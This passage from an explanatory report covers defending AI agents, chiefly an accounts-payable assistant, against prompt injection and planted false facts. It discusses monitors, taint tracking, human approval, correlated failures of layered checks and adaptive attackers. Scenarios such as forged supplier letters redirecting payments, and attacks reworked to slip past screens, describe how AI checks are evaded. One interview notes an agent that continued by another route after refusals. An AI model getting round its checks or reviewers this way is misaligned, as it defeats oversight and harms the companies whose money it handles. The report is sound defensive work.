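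The strictest monitor's figures are low partly because its permissions match the list that the researchers used to decide whether an action was authorised. A real company has no such list. Neither model is close to the current frontier, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a stronger model would propose the attacker's call.

### When rules are missing

A separate simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues estimates how much harm results when the policy is incomplete. It replaces the real model with a simulated one that always follows the attacker's instructions and tries every attack in a library. Each rule of the strictest monitor is present with a given probability. The harm score is the severity of the worst action in each episode, from 0 to 10, averaged over all episodes.

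| Share of rules present (simulation) | Average harm |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 1.62 |
| 60% | 3.21 |
| 40% | 5.32 |
| 0% | 10.00 |

In this simulation, losing a fifth of the rules more than doubles the harm. The numbers depend on the researchers' tasks and severity ratings, but it is plausible that missing rules increase harm, because an attacker needs only one gap. A missing rule in the simulation leaves calls unrestricted, whereas Agenra and CapLite deny any call that no rule permits. With that default, someone is likely to notice and report a forgotten permission because it blocks legitimate work, but a permission that is too broad is harder to notice because it doesn't.

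### Documents A and B at the monitor

The clerk's request includes Northgate's name and the September invoice but no account number, so the monitor has to get the number from another source. Whether the criminal gets the money depends on which source it uses.

Suppose first that the policy accepts any account number that appears in a retrieved document about Northgate. After reading Document A, the assistant proposes to pay £18,400 to the account ending in 9082. The monitor executes the payment because the request permits one, the supplier is right, the amount matches the invoice and the account appears in the letter. Document B leads to the same result, because 9082 appears in its notes field. In both cases, the planted text supplies an account number that the rule accepts, without changing the rule itself.

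Taint tracking would mark account number 9082 as coming from outside the company. A rule against paying accounts whose numbers come from untrusted sources would stop both payments. It would also stop payments to the genuine account whenever the number came from an emailed invoice, so the rule requires a trusted source of account numbers to replace the documents.

In Agenra, a policy can fix the source in advance with a placeholder that only one designated lookup can fill. If the software specifies, before the assistant reads anything, that the account must come from Northgate's entry in the vendor master file, the monitor denies 9082 for both documents, as the direct comparison with that file does.

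| Source of the permitted account number | Document A | Document B | Northgate really changes banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any retrieved document | Pays the criminal | Pays the criminal | Pays the new account |
| Bank-details field of the invoice | Denies 9082 | Denies 9082 | Pays the new account once an invoice shows it |
| The clerk's own words, as in CapLite | Asks the clerk | Asks the clerk | Asks the clerk |
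| Vendor master file | Denies 9082 | Denies 9082 | Waits until staff update the file |

The second row is less safe than it looks, because a criminal who learns of the rule can forge a whole invoice with 9082 in the right field. The safety of the third row depends on whether the clerk checks the number before confirming it.

Another design removes the account number from the model's control. The payment function accepts only a supplier and an invoice number and looks up the account itself, so neither document can change where the money goes. However, staff might then miss the attempted fraud. Tiffany and colleagues similarly point out that narrow tools are easier to restrict than general ones.

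The monitor also blocks edits to the supplier register during this task, since a request to pay an invoice does not authorise them. But if an employee asks the assistant to process the letter about Northgate's new bank account, that request authorises the edit, and the assistant takes the new account number from the letter. The monitor can then keep account 9082 out of the register only if changes to the register require evidence from outside the mailbox.

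### Permitted actions with false content

All the attacks that got past the strictest monitor in the real-model tests came from one task, in which the agent had to write a report on pressure readings. The user had asked for the report and the agent wrote it to the permitted place, but the planted text made the report false. This happened 2 times with the smaller model and 12 times with the larger. If the 156 episodes were spread evenly over the 13 tasks, every attack on this task succeeded against the larger model. The scoring may have undercounted successful attacks on the smaller model, because it counted only reports that contained the attacker's exact phrase.

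A stricter monitor of the same kind would not help, because the function and its destination are both correct. For the payment assistant, the equivalent is a weekly report to the treasurer that wrongly lists Northgate's new account as confirmed by telephone. The report moves no money, but someone might approve the change because of it. Document A could cause this error without containing any instruction to the assistant, if the letter included a false statement that the call had taken place.

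Sapien has the same weakness. Of the attacks that its policies failed to rule out, about 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on the meaning of text, which fixed code could not judge. More than a third of the AgentDojo failures involved a single goal, getting the agent to output a particular sentence in its final answer, which requires no tool call. CapLite also doesn't check the body of a message.

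The harm from text that gets past a monitor depends on what people do with it. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, a fully compromised model gets past the strictest monitor in 23.1% of episodes, but the average harm is 0.69 out of 10. The average is this low because the researchers rate each action by the tool it uses, and the attacks that get through average 3 points each (0.231 × 3 = 0.69). A false pressure report could lead an operator to keep a failing machine running. If such content were rated 9, the average would be about 2.1.

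Sapien can ask a language model to judge whether an email faithfully summarises a particular document. This check further restricts what the agent may send, and fooling the judge cannot loosen the other rules. But the judge reads the same untrusted text, and Tiffany and colleagues assume in their security analysis that an attacker can always fool it. Even a judge that hasn't been fooled would approve a faithful summary of the forged letter, as a grounding check would. Where a report consists mainly of figures, ordinary code can copy them from the instrument or the payment system, so that the model writes only the surrounding text. A claim that someone made a telephone call has no such source unless the company keeps a record of its calls.

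## Human approval

A permission check can establish that the assistant is allowed to send the treasurer the weekly report, but not that the report is true. Developers often leave such judgements to a person. The guardrail holds the proposed action, shows it to a reviewer and runs it only if the reviewer approves. The protection this adds depends mainly on what the reviewer can see and how often approval is required.

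### When a call goes to a person

Severity is the most common trigger for human approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that blocks actions on a deny list, runs low-risk actions on an allow list and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. Under the SANS and AWS guidance that Help Net Security summarises, high-impact actions go to a person whatever the model's confidence score, since a planted false fact can make a model more confident.

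A system can lower the threshold for human approval once a session is tainted, meaning the assistant has read untrusted text. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, each tool has a severity rating, such as 3 for writing a file, 5 for sending an email and 9 for changing a machine setting. Calls rated 8 or higher always need approval, and in a tainted session so do calls rated 3 or higher. For example, the assistant could send emails without approval until it opened a supplier's letter.

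A failed check is a third reason to ask a person for approval. Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, has a mode in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews each command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the software returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three commands in a row or twenty in a session. A check may also reach no verdict because its records are incomplete. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) suggests sending such cases to a reviewer with a clear statement of what is missing.

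For the accounts-payable assistant, a severity rule would send every payment to a person. A taint rule would send nearly all of them, because the assistant reads outside documents in almost every session. A rule based on mismatches with the vendor master file would send far fewer, because mismatches arise only for new suppliers and changed accounts.

### What the reviewer has to see

Hossain and colleagues describe a case similar to the payment assistant. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. An instruction planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and ask for permission to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what is in the file and what the user asked for.

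The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool and arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, plus the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
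| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen stated the combined effect in plain words, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, and linked it to the logged events. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Whether reorganising that information also helped is uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the last two screens.

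A good approval screen for the Northgate payment would therefore show £18,400 going to the account ending in 9082, using the values in the proposed call and not the assistant's description of it. It would also show that the account number came from an emailed letter and that the company's own file lists an account ending in 4417. The approval should cover only the exact values in the call, so any later change requires a new approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also recommends showing whether the action can be undone.

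If the screen shows only the assistant's summary, "Pay Northgate's September invoice to its new account", the reviewer has no independent basis for refusing. Adding the forged letter does not provide one and may make the request more convincing. The closest evidence comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw a RAG assistant's answer with the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported the assistant's answer and could then change their own answer.

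Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when physicians had been right and the assistant was wrong, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no passage supported the assistant, and in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which passages seemed supportive, so the citations may not explain the whole difference. The passages came from real guidelines and a textbook, and a forged letter that plainly states the wrong account number could be harder to resist.

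### Document A and the call-back

The mismatch between 9082 in Document A and 4417 in the vendor master file is a good reason for the reviewer to hold the payment, but it does not show whether Northgate has changed banks. To find out, the reviewer has to ask Northgate through a channel that the criminal does not control.

The reviewer should phone Northgate on a number the company had on file before the letter arrived, because the letter may include a number that the criminal would answer. Replying by email is also unsafe, because the criminal may have broken into the supplier's mailbox, as happened to the Australian construction firm's supplier. The reviewer should ask Northgate to read out its account number, because a busy employee could too easily say yes if the reviewer read out 9082 and asked for confirmation.

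The reviewer then records the number dialled, the person who answered and the account number they gave. Payment software can refuse to release the money until that record exists, which makes the call harder to skip than a warning on a screen. The treasurer's weekly report can also take its list of confirmed accounts from these records. If a letter falsely states that a call was made, that statement then never reaches the report.

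The same call would stop a payment caused by Document B. It would fail if the criminal had already persuaded staff to update Northgate's telephone number. Changes to contact details therefore need the same confirmation as changes to bank details, with the call made to the old number.

### Twenty-five requests

An agent under an attacker's control can ask again after a refusal. If a reviewer misses 10% of bad requests and each decision is independent, the probability of approving at least one of *n* is

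1 − 0.9ⁿ.

If a reviewer rejects nine out of ten malicious requests and each decision is independent, the chance of approving at least one is 10% for one request, 41% for five, 65% for ten and about 93% for twenty-five. Such a reviewer is therefore weak protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

In practice, a reviewer's earlier decisions affect later ones. Someone who has just refused nine payments to the same account will probably check the tenth carefully, but a tired reviewer may approve it. Repeated requests may also be hard to recognize as repeats. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still complying with the refusals.

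Ordinary code can count approval requests and deny any beyond a fixed number, which limits the damage no matter how tired the reviewer is.

### A simulation with an assumed reviewer

Aljumaily and colleagues also used their simulated, fully compromised model to test human approval. No people took part. The researchers assumed that the reviewer catches a bad request with probability

h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ,

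where *L* is the average number of approval requests per ordinary task and *k* counts the attacker's earlier attempts and requests. With *L* = 0.57, the reviewer catches 75% of bad requests at the start and 36% after ten earlier ones.

In the table, severe actions are those rated at least 8, and average harm is the same score used in the simulation of missing rules. The monitor is the strictest reference monitor from the permission checks.

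| Protection (simulation) | Episodes with a severe action | Average harm out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer only, no limit | 100% | 10.00 |
| Reviewer only, at most four requests | 73.2% | 7.59 |
| Reviewer only, at most two requests | 37.4% | 4.40 |
| Reviewer only, one request | 17.3% | 2.25 |
| Monitor only | 0% | 0.69 |
| Monitor, with review of severe actions | 0% | 0.69 |
| Monitor, with review also triggered by taint | 0% | 0.26 |

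Without a monitor or a limit on requests, even a reviewer who never tired would have allowed severe actions in 92.6% of episodes. Limiting each episode to one request cut the rate to 17.3% but also lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 99.5% to 95.4%.

Human review of only the severe actions that passed the monitor stopped no additional harmful calls, because the monitor had already blocked every harmful call of that severity. It still required 0.31 approval requests per ordinary task. The benefit came from reviewing milder calls, such as writing a report, after the session had read untrusted text. This required 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task and lowered completion by 0.8%.

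In accounts payable, human approval could require more work and provide less benefit than in the simulation. The simulation assumed that only 40% of ordinary tasks involve untrusted text, and that the reviewer was equally likely to catch any bad request, whatever evidence was available. A reviewer without access to the original readings or payment records is unlikely to notice a false report.

### How often people refuse

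The assumed starting rate of 90% is far above what Anthropic measured. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

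Anthropic published these figures to support making its classifier the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with their employer's money. But if the 13.6% applied independently to each request, an attacker would succeed 86% of the time with one request and 98% of the time with two. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production systems.

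In everyday use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do not approve every kind of request as readily.

A smaller study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found better results for review. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They were more alert to some consequences than others, with 88% approving an unrequested call to the airport but only 21% approving a public post about the user's trip.

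Asking less often did not improve these decisions. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged, including all seven unrequested ones, and blocked 53.9% of those seven. A third group set rules in advance and saw 10.9 prompts on average. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The study took about 11 minutes, which is too short to learn much about fatigue over a working day. Some of the unrequested actions, such as adding $12 travel insurance, may also have seemed useful.

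How rare the bad requests are probably matters too. They made up half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues and 7 of 18 in Yan's. Anthropic's study, where people did worst, had only one per session. The studies also used different tasks and screens, so the comparison is only suggestive. Hossain and colleagues warn that habit becomes the main risk when violations are rare, as they would be in most finance departments.

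Some approvals involve no review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that flaws in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A more elaborate display does not always help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned view of an agent's steps made users more confident, especially when they were wrong.

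### Automation bias among clinicians

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. The size of this bias varies widely between clinical studies.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment that found one of the largest effects. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. The experiment began with ten correct suggestions, which may have built up trust.

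In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 560 assessments include those in which the advice was right, so the 7% understates how often wrong advice misled the experts.

Other results are more favourable. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the assistant led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and to change 23 right answers to wrong ones. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, found no sign that physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes, though this does not show how many of the chatbot's errors they caught. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises another randomised trial, also from 2026, in which physicians working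 with AI did better than those using conventional resources but not demonstrably better than the AI alone.

These physicians used advice to answer a question, which differs from approving an action that software has already prepared. Forming one's own answer first is also not a complete safeguard, since Chanda's physicians recorded theirs before seeing the assistant's.

### What Article 14 requires

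According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU AI Act requires providers to design the systems it classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

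The AI Act does not require a person to approve every action, and it sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. Making overseers aware of automation bias may not be enough, since Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which flawed suggestions from a language model reduced the accuracy of clinicians who had been trained in AI. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) also describes an uneven division of responsibility between a system's provider and its deployer. The provider may design the approval screen, while the deployer decides how many requests each employee has to review.

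These duties do not apply yet. According to the AI Act Documents edition of *Article 14*, they are currently due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. Annex III does not list ordinary supplier payments, so the payment assistant would probably fall outside Article 14. Software that recommends drug doses could be covered through the medical device rules in Annex I.

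## Combining the layers and measuring what gets through

A company can put several checks around one payment: an instruction detector on incoming documents, a grounding check on the answer, a comparison with the vendor master file, and a person who approves unusual cases. Multiplying the checks' miss rates (the share of attacks each one fails to catch) gives the share that gets past all of them only if the checks fail independently, and checks that rely on the same documents often fail together.

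### Why miss rates do not multiply

Suppose a company has three checks in front of its payment function. Of the planted documents it receives, 70% contain an embedded instruction, like Document B, and 30% contain only a false fact, like Document A. Each check misses 10% of the embedded instructions and 90% of the false facts, so its overall miss rate is

0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.34.

Multiplying three miss rates of 34% gives 3.9%. But all three checks are weak against the same kind of document, so the calculation has to treat the two kinds separately:

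0.7 × 0.10³ + 0.3 × 0.90³ = 0.0007 + 0.2187 = 0.2194.

The first check misses 34% of attacks. Adding the second lowers the miss rate to 25%, and adding the third lowers it to 21.9%. That is more than five times the rate obtained by multiplying the three checks' individual miss rates. Nearly all the documents that get past all three contain false facts. A fourth check of the same type would lower the miss rate only to 19.7%.

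This is an optimistic case, because it assumes that the checks fail independently within each kind of attack. For any two checks tested on the same documents, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact joint miss rate as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. Multiplying is correct only when ρ is zero. In the invented case, two checks jointly miss 25%, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6.

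### Which checks fail together

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap for checks on AI agents' actions. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. A rule layer compared each action with 174 text patterns, and four language models judged the same actions.

The rule layer missed 13.4% of the bad actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Multiplying those rates gives an expected miss rate of 1.4% for the two together, and they actually missed 1.3%. By the same calculation, two judges that each missed 10.5% should have missed 1.1% together, but they missed 5.2%. Using judges from different companies barely helped.

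Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent checks,

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where *g* is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. For the two judges, *n* is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. A rule layer and a judge came to about two, and the three checks in the invented case come to 1.4.

A check's individual miss rate poorly predicted what it added to the other checks. An extra set of rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting an action sent to a human as missed, but the extra rules caught nothing that any combination of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of bad actions on its own, yet it caught two or three that each combination of judges had let through.

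These results do not show that pattern rules are enough. The rule layer missed 53% of the bad actions in a test set about cloud systems and similar subjects that its rules did not cover. On another team's collection of risky scripts, the rules and judges overlapped much more. Nobody tried to evade the checks, and Yang points out that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

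### Evidence the attacker cannot write to

Three checks that look different can still depend on the same planted text. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-layer defence against false facts. A document screen removes suspicious passages, a ranking step orders the rest by estimated trust, and three language models from different companies vote on the answer.

The researchers tested the three-layer defence on 100 questions from Natural Questions, with five planted passages for each. Against a fixed attack, the defence lowered the attack success rate from 79% to 1%, almost entirely because the screen removed the planted passages. When the researchers changed the passages to get past the screen, the attack succeeded in 62% of cases with all three layers on and 56% with no defence. On HotpotQA, it succeeded in 85% of cases with the defence and 86% without it.

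The later layers could not make up for the screen's failure. The ranking step favoured passages that agreed with one another, so planted passages could outrank genuine ones. On Natural Questions, this began when about 21% of the retrieved text was planted, not the 50% the researchers had predicted. The voting models all read the same passages, so when every passage was planted, their agreement score was 0.96 while the attack succeeded about 99% of the time.

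The company in the invented case would gain more from a check that uses different evidence. Suppose it replaces one of the three checks with a comparison against the vendor master file, and this comparison misses 34% of attacks of either kind, perhaps because the file lacks many suppliers. The new check is no better on its own than the one it replaces, but the three together now miss 8.5% of attacks (0.34 × 25%) instead of 21.9%. If a more complete file cut the new check's miss rate to 5%, the three together would miss 1.25%.

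These figures assume that gaps in the file are unrelated to what the other checks miss, and that nobody copies account numbers from supplier letters into the file.

### When a check fails or gives no answer

A check can crash, time out or give no verdict, as gpt-oss-20B sometimes did when it reached its token limit. The software then has to either let the action through (fail open) or hold it (fail closed).

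If the file comparison times out on 2% of payments and fails open, 2% of planted documents face only the two other checks. That raises the joint miss rate from 1.25% to about 1.7%. If an attacker can cause the time-outs, the miss rate rises to 25%. Failing closed avoids this, but it delays about 40 of 2,000 daily payments, nearly all of them genuine. The company can retry once before holding a payment. It should avoid running every check through the same provider, because one outage would disable them all.

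The right choice depends on how severe a mistake would be.

| Output or action | Checks | If a check gives no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of meeting notes | Monitoring afterwards | Release it and log the failure |
| Answer containing a supplier's bank details | Comparison with the vendor master file | Leave out the account number |
| Payment to the account on file | Permission check, and comparison of the amount with the purchase order | Retry once, then hold |
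| Payment to a new account | The same, plus a call to the supplier and human approval | Hold until a person completes the check |

Loosening one layer because another seems to cover it can be risky. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a system that combined a monitor that checks arguments with human approval and taint tracking. They compared a stricter rule, which always required approval for actions rated 8 or higher out of 10, with a looser one, which did so only for actions rated 10. When taint tracking worked perfectly, a compromised model carried out severe actions in 1.7% of episodes under the stricter rule and 1.5% under the looser one, so the looser rule appeared to save work without increasing severe actions. When taint tracking failed completely, the rate stayed at 1.7% under the stricter rule but rose to 7.7% under the looser one.

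With the strictest monitor, the same failure raised average harm from 0.22 to 0.69 out of 10, the same level as with that monitor alone. When only 80% of the rules were present, adding human review triggered by taint also helped, cutting average harm from 1.62 to 0.80.

The software's response to disagreement between checks also matters. When the models in Mohanty and colleagues' system disagreed, the software dropped the least trusted passage and searched again. During an attack, this could remove genuine evidence. With no attack, the software discarded a clean passage for 11 of 100 questions because the models had worded their answers differently.

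Some failures produce no error message. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as a judge, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of these, the only sign was a field recording which model had replied. Versions can behave very differently. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 bad actions. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 but raised many more false alarms, though the test conditions also differed somewhat. A company should therefore log which version answered and rerun its tests when the version changes.

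### Delay, cost and order

Checks that do not call another language model usually add little delay. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) reports an average processing time of 1,912 milliseconds per query, of which text generation took 1,866 and the defence roughly 5 to 35. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) reports a median added delay of 61 milliseconds. The framework's three layers lowered the average attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%, with a false-positive rate of 4.8%.

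A fast defence is not necessarily useful. In the intrusion-detection study, one of the three components accounted for nearly all the effect on results with planted documents. The system's F1 score was slightly lower with that component than with no defence at both poisoning rates tested.

Mohanty and colleagues' voting defense uses three model calls per question, or six if the models disagree, compared with one for the undefended system. The extra calls provided no protection against the adapted attack.

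Developers often run checks that need little compute first, so that heavier ones have less to do. This saves little when most requests are harmless, because a harmless request must pass every check. If a file lookup stops 40 of 2,000 payments, a language-model judge placed after it still reads 1,960. Using the judge only for the 2,000 payments, instead of for all 100,000 answers a day, reduces its calls by 98%. Checks that only read data can run at the same time, so the delay is only as long as the slowest check.

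Order matters more when a check changes the text or when the next check is a person. If a detector deletes an instruction from Document B, later checks receive the edited document instead of the original. The company should run every automatic check before it asks for human approval, so that reviewers do not review payments that code would reject.

### Testing with and without an attack

A single success rate depends on the mix of attacks in the test, so it can make a stack look safe. The three checks in the invented case miss 21.9% of attacks when 30% are false facts, but only 3.7% when 5% are. Testing each type of attack separately would show that the checks miss 0.1% of embedded instructions and 72.9% of false facts, whatever the mix.

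The tests also need to vary the number of planted passages. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested a detector that uses retrieval scores. It caught 59 of 60 outputs containing the attacker's answer when one passage was planted, but none when five were. The tests for the payment assistant should therefore include cases with one forged letter and cases with several copies of it. They also need genuine letters about changed bank accounts, to measure false alarms where they are most likely.

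Dahal and Xiong run each question four times: with clean and planted documents, and with the defence off and on. This reveals when a defence causes new errors. If it prevents the attacker's answer in a share *P* of cases and introduces it in a share *J*, the net reduction is

N = P − J.

A version of TrustRAG, which filters passages and resolves conflicts between them, was tested on 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each. It removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses but introduced it in 20 others, so the number of responses containing it stayed at 60 and *N* was zero.

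That count included any response that mentioned the attacker's answer. The researchers read the 40 changed responses and confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14, the model mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. A language-model judge that counted only endorsements found 35 without the defence and 11 with it, so a defence that had looked useless under the first scoring rule looked effective under this one. By the same measure, telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence increased endorsements from 35 to 61.

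Reports and advice need a judge or a human reader to score them. Payments are easier to score, because the test can record whether the software sent money to the wrong account.

Testing one layer at a time can also mislead. In *RAGuard*, training the retriever against planted passages left an attack success rate of 7.2%, while the leave-one-out filter alone reduced it to zero. The retriever training improved search rankings but added no measurable protection once the filter was on. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), the retrieval layer contributed 0.435 alone but only 0.148 with the generation layer on. The two layers removed many of the same planted passages, and the generation layer also withheld some correct answers. Developers therefore need to test the combinations they might deploy, including the complete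 stack.

### Attackers who know the checks

Mohanty and colleagues' results rose from 1% to 62% because the attacker knew how the first layer worked. Xu and colleagues found that few RAG defences had been tested against such an attacker. The exceptions they named were RobustRAG and RAGShield, which checks numerical claims. Many published defences against embedded instructions have done far worse once attackers adapted to them.

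Xu and colleagues recommend testing each control against an attacker who knows everything about the defence except its secrets, such as passwords and keys. The company could give an internal team a description of the checks, a fixed number of attempts, and feedback after each one. The team should attack a copy of the system that can't access real money.

The same team should also attack the assembled stack, because testing each layer alone does not predict how the layers will perform together. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards meant to stop a language model from answering harmful requests. In every comparison precise enough to judge, estimates based on each safeguard alone understated how many attacks got through. They also understated false refusals, predicting a rate of 60% when the measured rate was 83%.

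### Severity, completed work and reviews

A lower attack success rate does not always mean smaller losses. Suppose one stack lets 5 of 100 attacks succeed, and each redirects an £18,400 payment, for a total loss of £92,000. Another stack lets 20 of 100 succeed, but each raises an invoice by only £368, the most that the company's purchase-order rule allows, for a total loss of £7,360.

Extra layers can also lower the success rate of attacks without limiting the worst case. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, adding marked text and a detector to the strictest monitor lowered the success rate of single attacks from 3.9% to 0.3%. These additions made no difference against a fully compromised model. They also lowered the completion rate for benign tasks from 98% to 93%.

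One alarm is enough to stop a payment, so false alarms combine differently from misses. If each of three checks wrongly flags 5% of genuine payments, the stack flags 14.3% when the errors are independent and 5% when they always coincide. Measuring benign completion therefore requires running the whole stack on ordinary work.

Escalations, the cases a check sends to a person, should be counted separately. In Yang's test, GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 bad actions for review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if these counted as caught and 9.8% if they counted as missed, and changing how they were counted reversed five of the study's conclusions. The miss rate is 2.3% if reviewers stop 90% of the escalated actions, and 8.7% if they stop only 13.6%, the refusal rate among Anthropic's testers.

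Reviews also take time. At the simulated rate of 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task, 2,000 payments a day would produce 1,140 requests. If each took three minutes, the company would need 57 hours of review a day.

### How much the tests can prove

When no attack succeeds in *n* independent attempts, the true rate may still be above zero. The upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is

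3.84 / (n + 3.84).

The upper end is 16% for 20 attempts and 2.4% for the 156 attack episodes that Aljumaily and colleagues ran for each combination of defence and model. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,800 attempts.

These figures are less certain than they look, because the 156 episodes covered only 13 tasks and repeating a task adds less information than testing a new one. With the larger of the two real models, 7.7% of attacks got past the strictest monitor (Wilson interval 4% to 13%). When the researchers also accounted for the choice of tasks, the interval for one attempt with the best attack was 0% to 23%. For the same reason, a company should test many suppliers and document formats instead of sending one forged letter hundreds of times.

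Xu and colleagues propose a short card for reporting such results. The right-hand column below shows how the company might fill it in.

| Field | Example for the payment assistant |
|---|---|
| Stages attacked and defended | Supplier mailbox; proposed payment |
| Attacker's objective | Send a payment to the wrong account |
| Target | A request, known in advance, to pay a named supplier |
| Knowledge and access | Knows the checks but not the passwords; can send email |
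| Budget | Up to five letters per supplier and ten rounds of changes |
| System tested | Model versions, retriever, number of passages and active checks |
| Assumptions | The attacker cannot edit the vendor master file |
| Adaptive status | The attacker changes the documents after each failure |
| Usefulness | Benign completion |
| Delay | Median and slowest 5% of payments |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals and the number of different suppliers |

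The card has no fields for severity or escalations, so the company should add fields for the money lost and the number of reviews per payment. It should fill in one card for false facts and another for embedded instructions. Xu and colleagues warn against directly ranking attack success rates from studies with different attackers, budgets and targets, so the company should not choose between the chatbot framework and the strictest monitor by comparing their rates of 11.3% and 7.7%.
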